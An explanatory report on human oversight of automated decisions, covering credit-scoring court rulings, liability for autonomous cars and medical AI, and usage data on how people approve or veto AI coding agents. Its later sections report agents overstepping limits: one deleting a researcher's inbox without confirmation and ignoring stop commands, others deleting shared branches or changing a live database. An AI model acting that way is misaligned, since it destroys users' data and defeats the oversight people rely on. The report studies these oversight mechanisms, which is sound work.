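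German courts then disagreed about how much evidence claimants needed. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a legal review, reports that a regional court in Bayreuth presumed the score had been decisive, partly because lenders pay for it, and awarded the claimant €3,000. A court in Bamberg awarded €1,000. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific evidence that the score had determined the refusal, and dismissed claims without it. Rejected borrowers seldom have such evidence because the bank holds it.

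On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned four decisions that had required SCHUFA to explain its scores in more detail, and sent the cases back, according to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), a report on the technology site ifun.de. SCHUFA owes the fuller explanation only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences. But if SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company turned the person down soon afterwards, courts should presume that the score was the reason.

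Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption, which spares people from having to obtain a bank's internal records, and compares it to inferring lightning from thunder. But Hubrig objects that people can't examine the calculation until they have already lost a loan or a flat because of it. This matters to anyone who wants to correct an error before applying. The presumption is still a large practical gain over the position in Nuremberg and Munich.

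A new German rule on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, calls it the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring and says that people have the right to a human review and to contest the decision if a score is decisive for a contract. The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the amendment.

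The likely effect on lenders is mixed. PayTechLaw advises those that want to stay outside Article 22 to show that the score plays only a supporting role, and suggests documenting human involvement. A bank could respond by having staff look properly at income and savings, or just by having them sign a form.

### Moving liability to the maker

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates cars with driver assistance, where the driver is still responsible for the driving, from cars that can drive safely and legally with nobody watching. Keeping a person responsible for the driving in the second kind would defeat the purpose, because nobody could read a book in the car without risking prosecution for what it did.

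For each self-driving model, the government authorises a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is answerable for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the system is on, and is immune from offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding. But the user must still keep the car insured and roadworthy, and must take over if the car signals them to and allows enough time. The Act also makes it an offence to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think the car drives itself.

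An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a fault in the software. In 2025 the government planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis before then.

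Mercedes-Benz took on some of this responsibility voluntarily. In 2022 it began selling Drive Pilot in Germany, a system that drove the car in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h and let the driver look away. The driver had to take over within about ten seconds of a request. Company representatives told journalists that Mercedes would accept responsibility for a crash that the system caused while the driver used it correctly. German law already makes the vehicle's keeper, and so the keeper's insurer, pay most victims regardless of fault, and makes manufacturers pay for defective products, so the promise mattered mainly as an assurance to drivers that Mercedes wouldn't blame them for looking away.

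Mercedes later raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h, but in January 2026 the German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the company was leaving it out of the revised S-Class, the main model that had offered it, because demand was low and the system was expensive. Mercedes turned to a cheaper system that works in more places but requires the driver to keep watching, so liability returned to the driver. Drive Pilot let owners look away only in slow motorway traffic, which was probably too little for the price, regardless of who was liable for a crash.

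#### Eye screening without an eye doctor

The clearest case of a maker accepting liability is in medicine. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first system to make a screening decision from a medical image without a clinician also interpreting it. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in twelve months. People still have to carry out the action it selects.

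In the 900-patient trial behind the authorisation, the software detected 87.4% of more-than-mild cases and correctly cleared 89.5% of the other patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such a case, the software would miss about 13 of them and unnecessarily refer about 95 of the other 900.

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as intended, and bought malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued that this should be the rule for autonomous medical AI. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a similar policy, reasoning that developers are best placed to manage the risk.

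The maker also has a commercial reason to accept liability. Its customer is a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph well enough to check the result. If that doctor were liable for the 13 missed cases, buying the system would mean taking on a risk they couldn't control. The maker can spread the cost across all the tests. If one missed case in 500 led to a $500,000 claim, 13 missed cases would cost $13,000 on average, or $13 for each of the 1,000 tests. Being liable also gives the maker a reason to reduce the number of missed cases. Doctronic's original disclaimer in Utah would have weakened that incentive, despite the company's malpractice insurance.

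#### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 will impose some of this liability on makers, whether or not they volunteer, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale from an update, or from the lack of a security update, if the product is still under their control.

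Claims about software are often hard to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If the technology makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the court can also presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. Like the German court's approach to credit scores, these rules help people who need evidence from a company's files.

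The directive also makes human review less useful to the maker as a protection against liability. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause an injury, the maker remains liable to the victim for the whole loss. For example, if a faulty program recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse mistakenly approves it, the patient can claim the full loss from the maker, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. In the earlier pharmacy example, a signature cut the firm's share of the loss to 30%, but under the directive the firm would still be liable to the victim for 100%.

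The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help someone with a false benefit debt or a wrongly refused loan. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When it is negligent not to install a device

All these rules concern harm that a machine causes, but a firm can also be liable for harm that a machine would have prevented. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Other tugs on the route had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver.

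In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York held the owner of the tugs liable for not supplying radios, even though most companies didn't supply them. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to what is prudent, but wrote that a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A suitable radio was cheap and the danger was obvious, so courts could require one even if nobody in the business had it.

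A radio is decision support, since the tug's master still had to turn for shelter. The reasoning extends to machines that act, though, and Hand later gave it a form that makes this easier to see. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that an owner is negligent if

B < P·L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an automatic brake costs $200 and, over a vehicle's life, prevents a crash costing $100,000 in one vehicle out of 200. It saves $500 on average, so a delivery firm that refused to buy it would have trouble defending itself. If the brake only warned, and prevented half as many crashes, it would save $250 and the firm should still buy it, but the braking version at the same price would be the better defence.

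A firm can also use the same comparison of costs and benefits to defend itself. Regulators expected positive train control to cost far more than its safety benefits were worth, so before Congress required it, a railway would have had a strong argument that leaving it out was not negligent.

Medicine is partly an exception. American courts usually judge doctors by what other competent doctors do, which protects a profession that is slow to adopt a practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, even though the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Few courts have followed that ruling. A hospital that misses many vaccinations because it still asks doctors to approve them probably faces little risk of liability under *The T.J. Hooper* until automatic orders become normal practice.

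### The moral crumple zone

Liability can also fall on a person who had little chance of preventing the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

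Elish's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. Public accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes more than the design that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described can therefore have legal consequences if investigators judge operators by the skills they should have had.

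In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. American safety investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software didn't correctly predict her path. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to be off whenever its own system was driving. The test driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

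The driver was paid to watch the road, so it's hard to call the blame misplaced. But Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, with weak supervision and one fewer safeguard than an ordinary buyer of the same car would have had. Prosecutors considered whether each party had committed a crime and charged only the driver, while investigators examined what had caused the crash and criticised both the driver and Uber. A person who did something wrong can still be in a moral crumple zone if they receive too much of the blame.

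Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge is meant to avoid this problem directly. A rule that adds a human approver without giving them time, information or the authority to refuse would create it.

### Do human-oversight rules work?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy researcher Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies take three approaches: banning decisions made only by computer, stressing that officials may depart from the computer's advice, and requiring that human involvement be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these approaches requires of them. People struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and telling them they have discretion or showing them an explanation doesn't reliably help.

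Green's second and more serious objection is that an oversight rule can make a bad algorithm acceptable. An agency that couldn't defend a system on its accuracy can point to the official who signs each decision, and that official then takes the blame when a decision is wrong. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. In terms of the earlier inequality, the agency would have to measure r, the share of errors that reviewers catch, before relying on it.

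There is still a good case for such rules. A person can sometimes obtain facts the computer lacks, as Australian officials did when they asked for payslips before Robodebt. Review also limits how many decisions an organisation can make. A rule that forced Cigna's doctors to spend five minutes on each claim would have made many small denials unprofitable, even if the doctors had found no errors. Green's evidence doesn't count against this effect, which comes from the cost of review rather than the reviewer's judgement.

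Courts can also examine whether a human who signed off on a decision had any real part in it. The American judge in the Cigna case rejected the company's argument about pushing a button, and in 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled that Article 22 still applied to Uber's removal of some drivers from its app, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. But courts decide such cases one at a time, years after the fact. Green's requirement for evidence beforehand would do more, at least in government, if legislators were willing to let it block systems they wanted.

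Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, including many that assess people for credit or public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. For most systems, however, the Act doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a veto or a stop button can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as by face, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

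These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay, and Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, explains that legislators handled it separately from the proposed GDPR changes because the deadline was so close. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member states confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026 and agreed to approve it if the European Parliament adopted the same text. Under the compromise, the duties would apply from 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A lender could therefore have to follow the German scoring rule a year before the AI Act's oversight duties.

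### What happens inside the bank

The SCHUFA ruling relies on the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges didn't investigate this themselves. Later German rulings show how little anyone outside the banks knows about it. Judges in Bayreuth thought it would be highly unusual for a bank in a mass market to lend despite a bad score. PayTechLaw notes that higher courts pointed to laws requiring lenders to consider income and other factors, but those laws don't establish that banks actually do so.

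A bank's own records could show whether the score or the staff determine who gets a loan. Suppose the bank treats 600 as the lowest acceptable score. A researcher could compare applicants who scored 599 with those who scored 601, since the two groups should be almost identical in other ways. If the bank approves 80% of the higher group and 5% of the lower, the score determines the outcome, whereas rates of 80% and 76% would mean that staff are giving weight to other things. Repeating the comparison before and after November 2026 would show whether the new German rule changed lending or only the paperwork.

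Liability is harder to observe because makers and hospitals agree in private contracts who will pay for an error, insurers don't publish most of their terms, and many claims settle before a judge issues any ruling. Mercedes's promise and the eye-screening company's insurance show what each company offered to cover, but only their claims files would show how often they paid.

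## Usage logs and surveys: how people hand approval to AI agents

A coding agent is an AI model that can open files, change code and run commands, and that works through a task in many small steps. The companies that make these agents can measure how often users approve the agent's requests, because their software records each request and the user's answer. By contrast, outsiders rarely learn how often a bank's staff depart from a credit score.

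Agents have spread quickly among programmers. In surveys by the programming website Stack Overflow, 31% of developers said they used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

### From suggested lines to action by default

The first popular AI coding tools only made suggestions. GitHub Copilot, released in 2021, proposed the next few lines of code, which were added only if the programmer accepted them. Agents could write whole files and run the result, but at first they stopped for permission. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked by default before every file change and every command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who found this tedious could skip all the requests with a setting that had "dangerously" in its name.

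Earlier in 2026 Anthropic added a middle option, auto mode, as an opt-in preview. An automatic check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the others. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps on those plans. Organisations on the Enterprise plan initially had to turn it on themselves.

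| Stage | What the tool does | If the programmer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Suggests the next lines | The code stays as it was |
| Agent with approval | Proposes each edit or command | The agent waits |
| Agent with all approvals off | Edits files and runs commands | The action goes ahead |
| Agent with an automatic check | Does the same, within limits | The action goes ahead unless the check blocks it |

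Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report a similar change in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which now uses automatic review by default for new users. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

OpenAI gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by its agent Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. An automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. With manual approval, people would have received 720 requests instead of three.

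These figures show why companies like automatic review. But the figures measure only how many interruptions it removed, and a reviewer that approved everything would remove even more.

Asking for permission also delays the work, since an agent that asks at six in the evening may wait until morning for an answer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes, but those users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive.

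### Approval or veto?

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions.

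Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Anthropic argues that experienced users now watch the work and step in when necessary, which in this report's terms is a shift from approval to veto.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. A session usually has several turns, so users supervise more than this figure suggests. With four turns and a 9% chance of interruption in each, a user would step in at least once in about 31% of sessions. With a 5% chance, that share would be about 19%.

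It's less clear that these interruptions replace the lost approvals. Both rates are averages across experienced users, so the extra interruptions could come mostly from people who still approve each action. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who gave up after ten, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Comparing interruption rates in automatically and manually approved sessions, for the same users and similar tasks, would be much more informative.

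Users can also realistically veto the direction of an agent's work, but usually not a particular step, because the steps follow each other too quickly. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports an average of around ten actions per instruction. If a 45-second turn contains ten actions, a new one starts every 4.5 seconds on average, and a deletion can finish before the user has read the command.

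People seem to use their veto to correct the agent's work. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

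The February figures are good evidence that people still supervise the agent's work, but weak evidence that they would stop a dangerous action. The change looks sensible if the main worry is wasted effort or bad code, but interrupting an agent after it has wiped a disk doesn't help.

### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August they were approving 97%, although the mix of users and tasks had probably changed as well. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

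The same people evidently do reject plans, so general passivity doesn't explain the 97% approval rate for permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users can compare that with what they wanted, whereas a command may be a line of dense code whose effects depend on files they haven't opened. Plans are also much rarer than permission requests. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the 39% rejection rate is not an error rate.

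This fits how people and agents divide the work. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Expert users delegated more per instruction (about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices), and their sessions succeeded more often. An AI model made these classifications from transcripts, so the percentages are imprecise, but they still suggest that delegation isn't limited to careless or ignorant users.

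Many users had also turned their approvals into standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. 62% of users had used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

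Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as gradually growing trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead. If so, users who click "don't ask again" because they are tired also approve later requests that they will never see. Participants supervised agents by setting limits in advance, watching the work or reviewing the result. How closely they checked depended on the risk and on how much time they had.

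### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing harmful ran.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's check stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the check's rate stayed the same. Doctors who override most drug alerts similarly receive many warnings that are mostly unhelpful.

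| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Judging by the table, people who reviewed whatever the check allowed would have caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%, raising the overall rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the earlier inequality, r is very low for a reviewer who works behind a good automatic check. With testers like these, the extra approval step would be worthwhile only if it took almost no time or effort, or if the missed commands were extremely harmful.

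#### Were the testers typical?

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who has spent three years on a project knows which folder holds the customer records and would probably notice a command that deleted it. The testers were also paid to finish a coding task, so checking every command may have seemed like a distraction. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

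The fall from 17% to 5% should also be read with caution. Testers who approve requests quickly get through more of them, so those who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. The comparison would be more reliable if the vendor had randomly chosen when each tester saw the dangerous command. Fatigue is still a plausible explanation, and the usual one for this kind of pattern.

The comparison covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% and been useless, so judging the check that scored 89% also requires knowing how many harmless actions it stops. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions include at least one block. That is a tolerable rate of interruption, but it doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

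Anthropic sells the agent and wanted it to run longer without supervision, so it had a commercial interest in the result. It also chose the dangerous commands and built the check. An independent group using its own commands might find a smaller gap than 13.6% against 89%, but a gap this wide shouldn't be dismissed because of Anthropic's role.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison addresses the objection about unfamiliar code, because people were doing their own work. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, the overall rate of serious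 harm would be higher under auto mode.

When Anthropic described the system, it conceded that someone who carefully approves every action may lose some safety by switching to auto mode. It still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The test supports replacing an average reviewer with auto mode, but it doesn't show that auto mode can replace a good one.

A better test would insert fake dangerous commands at random moments into the normal work of a company's own staff, with their consent, similar to the fake phishing emails many employers send. The staff would know the code and have something to lose.

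### Do independent studies agree?

People scored much better in the most comparable independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 ordinary actions involving email, purchases and files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested.

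People who approved each action stopped about 60% of the seven out-of-bounds actions. An automated reviewer stopped about 54%, a difference that could be due to chance in a study of this size. Approval worked far better here than in Anthropic's test, probably because people saw only 18 requests, written in plain words, for actions such as spending money. More than a third of the actions were also out of bounds, so people had good reason to stay alert, whereas a programmer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

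Yan's participants still approved about 40% of the unrequested actions, though some may have been happy with the extra help. A third group could set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as each action came up. This group stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 that went through, they had approved 133 when asked.

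These results matter more as agents reach people who can't read code, because those users have almost no basis for judging a request to run an unfamiliar command. The Next Web reports that about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users are not developers, and that non-developers are adopting it three times as fast as engineers.

Developers' own reports are closer to Anthropic's account. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36%). Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions this way, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance.

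Careful code review is a reasonable way to catch bad code, but it can't reveal that a command copied a password to another computer, because the finished code contains no trace of that command.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with closer review or extra safeguards. This finding counts against the most reassuring interpretation of the February logs.

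The survey also has limits. Respondents reported their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because they were completed implausibly fast. About 79% of the final sample used Claude Code, so the respondents overlap with the people in Anthropic's logs even though the researchers are independent.

### When agents destroy data

Yan opens with a case in which both approval and veto failed. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirmation and kept going when told to stop.

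The researcher thought the agent needed approval, but the requirement was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow. By contrast, when Claude Code requests permission, the software holds the command until the user answers. An approval step or a stop button is reliable only if something outside the agent enforces it.

Anthropic's staff have had accidents with coding agents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. More recently, auto mode blocked a mass shutdown that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors.

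*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

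The 80 reports don't show that automatic approval causes more accidents. They make up 28% of the total, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off. The two shares would be roughly equal if the setting made no difference. This comparison is crude because the reports also cover other situations, and many may not mention the user's settings. A proper estimate would need the number of sessions and accidents in each mode.

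### What firms report

Surveys of firms seem to show a different pattern from usage logs. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 75% of firms were using AI. According to The Stack, a technology news site, 55% of the uses firms reported involved some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those, or 13% of all uses, the AI could make a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous.

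The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October and covered agents in more detail. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, but 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. That figure isn't comparable with the 2% from 2024, which counted uses of AI rather than firms.

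The inaction test gives a different impression of the same answers.

| How firms use agents | Share of firms | If staff do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | Nothing happens |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% | The action goes ahead if the rules allow it |
| Conditional autonomy | 22% | Some actions wait for approval |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | The action goes ahead |

A firm could choose more than one answer. On this reading, nearly half the firms had agents that could act without approval for each action, although the most quotable number was 2%. Firms were much more cautious about sensitive tasks such as making payments or executing trades. No more than 9% used agents for such tasks or planned to within a year, even though some retail brokers now let customers' agents trade without approval.

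Survey results can vary widely with wording. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The two surveys covered different firms, but such a wide gap probably has more to do with what counted as autonomy. An agent that can send a routine email by itself has some autonomy, but few people would call it broadly autonomous.

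### Why the logs and surveys differ

The sources count different things. Suppose a bank has 500 developers who each run four agent sessions a day and use automatic approval in 40% of them. Each day, the bank has 800 sessions in which nobody approves the individual actions. A survey would count the bank as one firm, and the bank might honestly describe its agents as acting within predefined rules.

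A fully auto-approved coding session may also fall outside the survey's idea of broad autonomy, which covers agents that start work themselves as well as carry it out. A programmer who gives Claude Code a task hands over the intermediate steps, but has started the work, will probably make most of the planning decisions and may review the finished code.

Surveys also usually go to someone who knows the firm's policy, while logs record which settings individuals chose. If a policy requires approval and a developer clicks "don't ask again", the survey and the log can differ and both be accurate. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects scrutiny, which suggests that the gap between policy and practice may be widest when people are busiest.

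Software development accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's public interface for developers, and finance for only a few per cent. Programmers can test code and often restore an earlier version, which lowers L in the earlier inequality, whereas a bank can't rerun a payment to check whether it was correct. The logs also cover many individuals and small teams, and leave out everyone who doesn't use agents.

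Logs give an incomplete picture of human oversight. Anthropic found that 73% of actions on its public interface appeared to involve a person in some way and that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But an AI model made these judgements, and checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. The company also can't see what customers do after the agent responds. A trade that looks automatic in the logs might go to a person for approval or be part of a simulation.

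The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, and the coding logs show the same shift. It is harder to tell how far British finance has moved, because "conditional autonomy" can describe an agent that asks for approval on every payment or on one in a thousand.

A survey could avoid much of this confusion by asking firms how many actions their agents took last month and how many of those would have gone ahead if no employee had responded. Firms that keep agent logs could count the actions instead of estimating them. But many firms may not have the records to answer, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.
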